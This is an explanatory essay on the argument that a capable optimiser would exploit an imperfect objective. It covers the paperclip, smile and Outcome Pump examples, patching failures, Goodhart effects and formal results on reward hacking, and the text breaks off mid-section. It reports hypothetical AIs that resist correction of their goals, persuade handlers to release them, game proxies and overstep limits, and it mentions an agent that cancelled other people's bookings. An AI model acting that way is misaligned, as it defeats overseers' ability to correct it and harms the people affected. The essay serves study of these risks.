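# The maximiser worry: would a sufficiently capable optimiser exploit any objective it is given?

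## What the worry is and what it assumes

The maximiser worry is the argument that a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system pursuing a fixed goal will find ways of meeting it that its makers neither foresaw nor wanted, and that the danger grows as the system becomes more capable. The two writers who did most to develop it in the early 2000s were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

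The best-known illustration of the worry is a machine that makes paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) asked what might follow if people built a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, from science to social skills. He argued that such a machine need not have humanlike motives. It might serve humanity with no urge to rebel, or it might have one arbitrary goal, such as "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist any attempt to change it. He suggested that a well-meaning team of programmers could create the paperclip machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine would then turn first the whole earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

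Bostrom reasoned that a maximiser would resist correction because an agent weighs its options by what they do for the goals it has now. If its top goal is X, turning itself into an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, so the agent would judge the change a bad option. He thought a machine that starts out friendly would stay friendly for the same reason, and he took that as grounds for building machines with one explicit top goal. The reasoning need not apply to people, whose drives compete and who may have no top goal.

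### Before the paperclips

An earlier version of the story was about mathematics. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on it, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky recalled hearing this version from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, told nearly the same story and referred readers to Yudkowsky for the analysis. He placed it fourth in a list of sudden ways humanity could end, ordered roughly by probability. Just ahead of it were nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets switched off.

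Who first thought of paperclips is unclear. Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips on a mailing list in March 2003, and Bostrom presented his paper that summer, but people write conference papers months ahead, so the dates settle little. The edit history of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, shows the credit moving from Bostrom's paper to conversations between the two men. A later version, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, credits Yudkowsky's message. (Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the story to make a different point, about goals that arise inside a system during its development.)

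Yudkowsky's change of mind matters more than who described the problem first. In 2001 he saw two routes to the mathematical catastrophe. In the first, the machine has a decent top goal and is solving the problem only to help whoever asked, but it fails to notice what its plan will do to everybody else. He expected such mistakes to become rarer as machines became more intelligent, because a machine clever enough to dismantle the solar system would also notice that doing so is unfriendly. He also expected laboratories to see plenty of small mistakes first. In the second, the programmers make the proof itself the top goal. This leaves out the context in which they wanted it, including the fact that nobody would kill six billion people for a proof. Yudkowsky thought only "sheer gibbering stupidity" could lead a team to do this.

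Three years later, Yudkowsky was less sure that good sense would be enough. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he gave two examples of what he now called the hard part of the problem. A machine built around a reward button, which users press when it pleases them, might fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing total reward. A machine trained to make humans smile might end up with a goal that tiny smiley faces would satisfy, and cover the solar system with those. He also warned that a team could work out how to keep a machine's goal stable through every round of self-improvement and still not know how to choose a goal that does "what the programmer thinks it does". He wrote that extra computing power "helps not at all" with making AI friendly.

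### The terms of the argument

An objective is a rule for scoring outcomes or actions, and people build, train or tell a system to score well on it. The points system in Scrabble is an objective for the players. An optimiser is any system or process that searches for high-scoring options, as a route planner does when it compares routes and returns a fast one.

An objective is often a proxy, meaning that it only approximates what its makers want. For example, a call-centre manager who wants to help callers might pay staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. The true value of an outcome is how good it is by the makers' own standards, whatever its score. In the call centre, that depends on whether callers get their problems solved. A worker who hangs up on difficult callers exploits the objective, which means scoring highly in a way the manager did not intend and would reject.

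Capability covers how many options a system can find, how well it predicts their results and how well it can carry them out. A child and a locksmith may both want to get through the same locked door, but the locksmith thinks of more ways to open it, knows which will work and has the skill to use them.

Outcomes are rarely certain, so a system that chooses well has to weigh them by their probability. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a commuter values arriving on time at 10, slightly late at 8 and very late at 0. A train that is on time nine days in ten and very late on the other has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A bus that is always slightly late has an expected utility of 8.

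A maximiser is an optimiser that picks the option with the highest expected score, however small its lead over the next best. For example, a driver who judges petrol stations by price alone will cross the city to save a penny. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the paperclip version's utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, so it never has enough. It need not examine every possible action, but given two actions whose consequences it has worked out, it always takes the one it expects to yield more paperclips. A weak maximiser might compare buying more wire with running a night shift, while a far more capable one following the same rule would compare far more options.

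Let A be the set of options the system has found, U its objective and V the true value. The maximiser picks the option a in A with the largest expected U(a). This rule does not depend on V, so if the makers get an outcome they like, it is because the option with the largest expected U also happened to have a high V.

### Neither malicious nor stupid

The machine in the paperclip case sacrifices nothing by its own standard, because life, love, variety and most of what humans care about are not among its aims. A human who behaved the same way would be sacrificing all of these, which would be stupid. Readers new to the case often conclude that the machine must be stupid too, and the LessWrong entry grants that its behaviour may look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence.

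A better version of the complaint is that such a clever machine would understand what its makers meant. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom agrees in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it would. It may know that people who asked for smiles were hoping for happiness, but its goal is still the smiles they specified. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on Bostrom's views, attributes the danger to a powerful nonhuman agent that lacks common sense. That phrase can mislead. If common sense means knowing what people would say about a plan, a highly capable system has it, since predicting results is part of capability, but nothing in its objective makes their reaction count.

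The worry doesn't require malice either. Yudkowsky writes in his entry, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and explains that human bodies contain atoms it can use for something else. He made the same point in a list of claims he put to the economist Bryan Caplan, asking which ones Caplan denied. The list begins with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan (2016) agreed that they are not automatically nice but found the rest of that item too full of jargon to judge.

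### The argument in five premises

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky numbered the steps in quite this way, but their argument needs all five:

1. The system has a fixed objective that differs somewhere from what its makers want.
2. The highest-scoring options lie where the two differ.
3. A capable enough system can find those options and carry them out.
4. The system will choose by score, and not by habit, by norm or by its makers' intent.
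5. The result is catastrophic, and nobody can undo it.

The worry depends heavily on the word "fixed" in premise 1. If the makers could rewrite the objective whenever they disliked the results, a mismatch would be an ordinary bug, but Bostrom's machine stops them from rewriting it. Yudkowsky had noticed the same problem in 2001. He saw that a machine has a motive to resist any change to its top goals if it takes them to be correct by definition, so he wanted machines that could regard their own goals as possibly mistaken or incomplete.

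Premise 2 is much stronger than premise 1, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. A route planner that badly misjudges the travel time on one mountain track has an imperfect objective, but if it still rates that track as the slowest road on the map, every route it recommends may be excellent. The argument works only if there are errors among the options that score best. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, in which destructive and unforeseen means satisfy the request better than anything the makers had in mind. If the request is for smiles, altering people's facial muscles or brain chemistry may satisfy it better than making them happy.

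Premise 3 requires that the system can both find such an option and carry it out. Bostrom supposed in 2003 that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, and that it could bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it. Even a machine confined to one computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to let it out. Under this premise, an objective may also do no harm for years while the system is too weak to reach the worst options, then become dangerous once the system is capable enough, even if nobody has changed the objective.

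In the call centre example, most of the staff know that hanging up would raise their numbers, but decency, pride in the job, or fear of the sack stops most of them from doing it. Premise 4 is that a capable AI system would have no such restraints unless its objective happened to include them. This is true of a maximiser by definition, so the premise is really a prediction that the capable systems people might actually build will be maximisers, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

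Premise 5 separates the worry from everyday complaints about badly designed targets, which usually end when somebody notices the damage and changes the target. According to the reading guide's summary of his book, Bostrom reserves the term "malignant" for failures that involve human extinction. Such failures allow no second try. They also presuppose a great deal of success, since a botched project tends to produce a machine that does little. Other outcomes would also satisfy the premise. Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk includes outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and in 2003 he described a "false utopia" that people might now think desirable but that had permanently lost some things essential to human flourishing. Yudkowsky argues for this premise from instrumental goals, such as acquiring matter and energy, which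 help with almost any objective.

People can reject the argument at different premises. Someone might accept premises 1 and 2, and so agree that most objectives have loopholes, but doubt that capable systems will use them, a claim that also depends on premises 3 and 4. Someone else might reject only premise 5, expecting systems to use the loopholes constantly but the result to be a long series of expensive nuisances that engineers clear up one at a time.

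### What "any objective" means

Even a very capable optimiser would not exploit every possible objective, though people often state the worry that way. If an objective ranks every option exactly as its makers would, the top-scoring option is the one they most want, and no amount of searching will find a high-scoring option that they would reject. If an objective gives every option the same score, the system might do anything or nothing, but it cannot exploit the objective, because no option scores better than any other.

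Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky believed the literal claim that a sufficiently capable optimiser would exploit any objective. Bostrom wanted friendliness to be the machine's top goal, and suggested that its makers, instead of spelling the goal out in full, could ask the machine to estimate what they would have decided after very long and careful thought. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Yudkowsky's 2004 paper proposed a safe goal. The machine would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, and only so far as those wishes agreed. If the wishes proved too chaotic to work out, the young machine was to call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

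A more modest reading is that nearly any objective people could write or train would go wrong if a sufficiently capable system pursued it. Yudkowsky's 2004 examples support this reading. Pleasing users and making humans smile are goals a sensible team might pick, and he thought both could end with a solar system full of worthless things. The LessWrong entry is starker. It says that an all-powerful machine needs a goal sufficiently close to human values, and that seemingly small deviations could lose most of what matters. Even a goal as worthy as eliminating cancer would be enough to cause disaster, it argues, since vaporising every human achieves it. Bostrom's 2003 paper gives weaker support. He wrote that programmers could make a disastrous mistake, but didn't estimate how many of the goals they might choose would be mistakes. His 2014 discussion of perverse instantiation comes closer to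 this reading.

The remaining reading is that any imperfect objective would fail given unlimited search. This leaves open how good an objective people can produce and how hard any real machine will search. In 2001, Yudkowsky used something like it as a rule for designers. He wrote that no safety measure should depend on the machine having limited intelligence, because such measures would "fail utterly in the long term".

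Of the three versions, the one about objectives that people could write or train fits the two authors' texts best, though Bostrom in 2003 is the more guarded of the two. This version also needs a different kind of evidence from the one about unlimited search. A theorem might settle what happens to an imperfect objective as search grows without bound, but it would not show how closely people can match their real wishes when they write or train an objective, or how much search it takes before the remaining gap does harm.

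## Why the highest-scoring option is often one nobody wanted

Premise 2 requires an objective's errors to be among the options that score highest. Yudkowsky and Bostrom defended it mainly with imagined cases in which the option that best satisfies a reasonable-sounding request is terrible.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007) described one of the most detailed cases, which involves no AI, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until the outcome the user specifies occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times in 100. The pump makes some futures more likely than others according to a score, without having a mind.

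In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body away from the building, so this future scores very well.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1, which should steer the pump away from outcomes the user would hate. But as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on them. Pressing the button is only a proxy for regret, so a future in which the user is horrified but cannot reach it scores as well as one in which they are content.

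If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A more powerful pump might set off a nuclear weapon or fling her out of the solar system. Yudkowsky argues that people overlook such outcomes because they don't consider plans they would find appalling. They judge whether a request is safe by checking it against a short list of decent options, but the pump selects from a far longer list.

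In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the story as a claim about what a superintelligence could not understand. He meant it to show how much information it takes to specify what people want.

### Two machines that make people smile

In Bostrom's example of a machine told to make people smile, paralysing everyone's face into a permanent smile is more efficient than telling jokes. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the technology-ethics institute IEET, recounts what happens when the programmers try to repair the goal. If they ask for smiles without direct interference with people's facial muscles, the machine could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask for happiness instead, it could put electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leave them in a permanent "bliss loop".

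Yudkowsky used the example of tiny smiley faces to criticise a real proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this idea contradictory because it assumes that a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy couldn't tell a smiley from a human face.

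Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replied that a machine could distinguish a human smile from a molecular smiley and still count both as smiles, because the examples it learned from included nothing like the molecular smiley. He added that fixing this would not be enough, because a machine with exactly Hibbard's idea of a human smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of the faces.

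Hibbard had some grounds for complaint, because he had also proposed using voices and body language, which Yudkowsky's example leaves out. These extra signals might well rule out the smiley faces, but they would not obviously rule out a drug that made people look, sound and move as if they were happy.

### Ambiguity and extremes

Ambiguity alone would cause disasters like these only occasionally. "Make people smile" could cover a laugh at a joke, a polite smile at a neighbour or a painted portrait, and a system might act on the wrong meaning. Suppose a thousand actions would satisfy a request and ten of them are horrible. A system that chose among them at random would do something horrible one time in a hundred, and better wording could reduce the risk further. But if one of the ten has the highest score, a maximiser will choose it every time.

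Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that strange options are unusually likely to have the highest scores. He uses the term for the tendency of the best-scoring option to lie at an extreme edge of what is possible. If an objective counts smiley faces, for example, the best-scoring option is to make them tiny, even though nobody specified a size, because a limited amount of matter makes more faces if each one is smaller.

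Edge instantiation is a special case of a simpler mistake, which Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes. (Arbital was a reference site that carried much of Yudkowsky's work on AI.) A programmer considers some options, finds that a pleasant one scores best on the objective U, and concludes that a machine maximising U will do something pleasant. But the machine searches a larger set of options, including one with a higher U and a much lower true value V. The missed option need not be extreme, though Yudkowsky expects that it usually will be. He places both ideas under Bostrom's broader term, perverse instantiation.

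Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in an outcome, maximising it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may hate the result. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that makes humans as safe as possible and reduces their freedom to zero.

Russell was right to say "often", because an optimiser changes a variable missing from its objective only if doing so helps the score. If a factory owner leaves the colour of the front door out of the plan, the door will probably stay the colour it is. But many of the things people value use up money, time, energy or space, and an optimiser can nearly always find another use for those.

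George Dantzig, one of the founders of mathematical optimisation, had a similar experience, which Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) retells from his 1990 essay. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight, and Dantzig had a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his meals from over 500 foods. The diet had to make him feel as full as possible on under 1,500 calories a day, and he scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, though the rest of it was odd but conceivable.

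His data listed vinegar as containing no water, so the model predicted that he would feel fuller the more of it he drank. A wrong entry for one food in 500 would rarely matter to somebody picking foods at random. The computer chose vinegar because it was picking foods by their scores, and a food that the model badly overestimates scores well.

### Why early results can look reassuring

Suppose a planner has 100 units of effort to spend on output and safety. Its objective counts only output, but the people who built it value output multiplied by safety. At first the planner is not very capable, so it finds uses for 20 units in each and leaves 60 idle. As it improves, it finds ways to put more units into output.

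| Output (the score) | Safety | Idle | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first two rows, each extra unit of output adds 20 to the true value. When output reaches 100, the true value is zero, not the 2,000 a manager might expect from extending that trend. The objective is the same throughout, but once the idle units run out, the only way to get more output is to take effort away from safety. The planner has no reason to choose the best split, which is 50 and 50 and worth 2,500.

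Bostrom tells a similar story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this in roughly the intended way, by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money. It gets better at all of these as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more fully and reliably. The AI need not have been hiding anything before then, because it had not yet thought of the electrodes.

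How bad the outcome is depends on how the parts of true value combine. In the planner's case, output and safety are multiplied, so true value falls to zero when all the safety is lost. Suppose instead that true value is the square root of output plus the square root of safety. It then rises from about 8.9 to 13.4, when the idle units run out, and falls to 10 as safety drops to zero. Pushing the objective to its limit still loses much of the gain, but the makers end up better off than at the start.

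### Why patching may fail

The natural fix is to forbid whatever went wrong, which works here because the objective left out only one thing. If the makers require at least 20 units of safety, the planner puts 80 units into output and 20 into safety, and everyone is fairly happy. But if the objective also left out rest for the staff, true value is output times safety times rest, and a split of 60, 20 and 20 is worth 24,000. With a rule protecting only safety, the planner puts 80 units into output, 20 into safety and none into rest, so the true value is zero again.

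Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a long series of such repairs. An AI with the goal of human happiness starts by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, so it considers cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it plans research into a new one. After further penalties, it considers building a separate machine to administer the heroin, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign. Eventually it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the programmers think they have succeeded. Later it becomes so capable that they can't edit it against its will, and it discovers that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

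A penalty rules out an option but not the feature that made it score well, so the replacements resemble each other. Heroin scored well because it changes brain chemistry directly, and many other things do too.

Dantzig had the same trouble with his diet. After he struck vinegar off the list of foods, the computer recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, and the computer recommended two pounds of bran. He capped the bran and got two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which apparently had much the same nutrients. His wife, Anne, then put him on a diet of her own, using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

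Patches do not always fail this way. Arbital lists three conditions for the failure: the system must search for ways to reach some result, it must have too many options for anyone to check them all, and its makers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is equivalent to it. Tax law is closer to the dangerous case, since people who lose one loophole often find a similar one. A reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when a rule change blocked one of its strategies, the program found another close to it.

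Another comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objects that real engineers know their systems well enough to write fairly general patches, and to see when they should fix the underlying model instead. Dantzig's experience partly supports this, since a sensible upper limit on every food would have blocked all four of his strange menus at once. An equivalent limit is harder to specify for a machine that can act anywhere and has the goal of making people happy.

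### What the mechanism assumes

Yudkowsky lists the orthogonality thesis as one of two assumptions behind edge instantiation. The thesis is that intelligence alone does not give a machine good goals. An intelligent machine can still have good goals if someone supplies them.

The other is that human values are complex. If they were simple, programmers could write them out in full, and the most extreme way of satisfying them would be the best possible outcome. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky tries to show how much even a small wish leaves out. The person outside the burning building wants their mother alive, but also unburnt and not traumatised. They would accept the death of the family dog if that were needed to save her, but would rather avoid it. They may not know how to weigh her life against a convicted murderer's. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description could cover all such judgements,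 but denies that it would be short.

However complex human values are, a small omission is disastrous only if they behave more like the multiplied numbers in the planner's case than like the square roots. Yudkowsky believes that some of them do. In a passage that Danaher quotes, he compares a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine correct digits out of ten, which does not reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted. He also imagines aliens who share nearly all human values but are much less easily bored, and who might spend most of their computing power replaying one perfect experience. The example suggests that our tendency to get bored might be indispensable, but it doesn't show how many other values are, or how likely programmers are to miss one.

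### Were the examples chosen to fail?

Many critics have said that no competent designer would build any of these machines. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky relied on examples that "fail trivially" instead of demonstrating a general problem. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, added in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that nobody should write a program that acts as if it has "a blank check" to spend the world's resources on anything, paperclips included. Davis thought a minimal ethical standard would be easy to state. The makers could name some admirable people, now dead, and tell the machine to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. Davis acknowledged that this relies on the machine understanding people well, but so do Bostrom's own solutions.

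A handful of disasters cannot show that most objectives have disastrous maxima, as the critics say. Bostrom and Yudkowsky picked cases that make the mechanism easy to see, but they did not invent all the bad objectives. Hibbard published his proposal in a journal, and Dantzig, who knew as much about optimisation as anyone alive, wrote the vinegar objective for his own diet. At a conference in 2009, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent AI researcher, proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep finding better ways to compress the data from its senses. He expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that it would instead lead to devices that encrypt long strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random at first and then turn out to be almost perfectly compressible, which would be a larger gain in compression than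 any painting could offer.

Current systems can also go wrong on ordinary requests that nobody designed to make them fail. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), mention an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant.

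Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that a system might take commands too literally, but expect it to fail in some minor job long before anyone trusts it with an important one. A robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that long training on a single objective is notorious for producing such behaviour, but they think the resulting agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

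Their robot fails early because theft is an option from its first day, whereas the sponsor's AI passes every early test because the electrodes are not yet an option. Which is the better model depends partly on how quickly new options arrive and partly on what the testers measure. In the planner's case, the first unit taken from safety lowers the true value from 1,600 to 1,539. A tester who increased the planner's ability one unit at a time and measured true value directly would notice the fall while nearly all the value remained. A tester who watched only the score would see it improve steadily as the true value fell to zero, and one whose next version jumped straight from 80 to 100 would notice the fall too late.

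A commenter named Paul, responding to Arbital's article on patches, agreed with most of its argument but drew a different lesson. He thought any design with this problem would be unworkable for many other reasons too, so sensible people would look for designs that do not maximise an explicit objective, rather than build a maximiser and then add penalties. The article's author replied that their real disagreement might be over whether advanced systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", and bet that even Paul's preferred designs would do so somewhere inside.

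## What the mathematics of imperfect objectives shows

Maximising an imperfect objective can be harmless. Suppose a proxy U never misjudges an option's true value V by more than 1 point. The option with the highest U might be 1 point worse than it looks, and the truly best option might be 1 point better than it looks, so a maximiser of U ends up at most 2 points below the best option, however many options it searches. It can do great harm only if the proxy is badly wrong about some option within its reach.

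But errors can be larger than they seem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system whose proxy rewards the valuable goal its makers want it to reach, but also gives a little credit for a stepping stone on the way. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the system can reach it only once every thousand steps, which averages 0.1 a step. If the proxy gives 5 for each step spent on the stepping stone, the system will score best by staying there for ever. The error of 5 is a twentieth of the goal's value, but fifty times what the system could earn per step by doing what its makers want.

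### Four Goodhart effects

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four effects. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the option that measures highest also selects for errors in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, very high measurements come from conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal, and the relationship no longer holds there. In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' results by altering the marks. In adversarial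 Goodhart, somebody with other aims exploits the measure, as people in colonial India supposedly did when they bred cobras to claim a bounty on dead ones.

Some of these do much less damage than others. Suppose that candidates' ability and the errors in a test follow the same bell curve, independently of each other. A candidate who scores 6 points above average can then be expected to be only 3 points above average in ability. The test overstates the top scorers' ability, but a higher score still predicts greater ability, so an employer who tests more people and hires the top scorer will, on average, get someone better. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In a case this simple, it reduces the expected gain from stronger selection but never turns it into a loss.

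### Searching harder for the best answer

A small example in Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows how true value can rise and then fall. A language model gives one of three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

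The proxy looks good on the model's ordinary answers. Its correlation with true quality is about 0.88, and it correctly scores the first answer well above the second. Its one serious mistake is to overrate the third answer, which the model rarely gives. Gans proves that if developers train the model harder and harder to raise its score, it ends up giving the third answer every time, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

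Now suppose the developers leave the model unchanged, draw n answers from it and keep the one with the best score. Gans does not work out this case, so the calculation here is new, using his numbers. The third answer has the best score, so they keep it whenever it appears. The chance that it never appears is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that every draw is the second answer is 0.49ⁿ, so the expected quality is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

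| Draws | Chance of keeping the third answer | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The first few draws help because they nearly always turn up something better than the second answer. Four draws is the best number, and with nineteen or more the developers would do better to take the first answer they get. True value falls here because more draws make the developers more likely to find the mistake, whereas in the earlier example of output and safety it fell because the planner ran out of idle resources.

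The rarer the mistake, the more search it takes to find it. If the third answer came up once in a million draws, a hundred draws would almost never include it, and the expected quality would be about 0.9.

### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked what would make a proxy safe to optimise at every step. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true value. Their results cover policies (rules for what to do in each situation), including those that act partly at random. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

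"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves a strict condition for the case where every policy is available, including those that choose at random. If the proxy and the true objective each distinguish between at least some policies, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. Suppose three actions, A, B and C, have true values of 3, 2 and 0, and a proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0, which puts them in the right order. Tossing a coin between A and C has an expected score of 1.5, which beats B's 1, and an expected true value of 1.5, which is worse than B's 2. Switching from B to the coin toss therefore raises the score and lowers the true value, so the proxy is hackable. To avoid this, a proxy must get the relative spacing between its scores right as well as the order. Limiting the choice to policies that score close to the maximum does not help,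 because the same disagreements occur among those on a smaller scale.

The theorem supports the maximiser worry less than it seems to. A maximiser with this proxy picks A, which is what its makers want most. The proxy fails the test because it misranks options below A, and those errors don't affect the choice of a maximiser that can reach A.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even when the proxy fails to reward something wonderful. For example, a proxy that rewards clean dishes doesn't reward solving climate change, but a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve it. The researchers also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

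If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks some of them above others without copying the true objective's ranking. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, for a proxy to be unhackable, each room it includes must matter at least as much as all the rooms it leaves out combined.

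A later definition is based on the top of the ranking instead. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, Laidlaw and colleagues consider only proxies that correlate with the true objective under some reference policy. They call such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. With the model's ordinary behaviour as the reference, Gans's proxy is hackable in this sense, but the proxy for A, B and C is not. This definition is closer to what premise 2 requires.

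### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that leave out something people value. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy counts only some of the attributes.

They proved that if optimising the proxy brings the world to a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could still trade a little of an omitted attribute for something the proxy measures, so the state would not be final.

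How much this matters depends on how low the qualities left out of the proxy can fall. The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If none of the four can fall below zero, maximising the proxy gives about 7.1 for each of these two and zero for the others. Utility is then about 14.1, compared with 20 for a website that balances all four equally. The designers may still prefer this website to having none.

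A second theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. Optimising any such incomplete proxy to its limit will push utility down to any chosen level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when no gain in one attribute can make up for an endless decline in another (mathematically, when the feasible states above any given utility form a closed and bounded set). Skalse and colleagues describe the condition as diminishing returns combined with rising costs. If each unit of well-being given up always yielded a unit of revenue worth just as much, the designers would lose nothing and the theorem would not apply.

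Diminishing returns are common, so the condition is plausible for much of what people care about. But the result also requires that the system push the proxy to its limit and that the proxy stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people who revise the proxy at regular intervals, as resources shift, can keep gaining from the same system.

### Rare and enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a proxy's score as the true value plus an error. Its results depend on how often extreme errors occur. Human height has a light tail, meaning extreme values become rare so quickly that nobody is three times the average height. Wealth has a heavy tail, so a few people have thousands of times the average.

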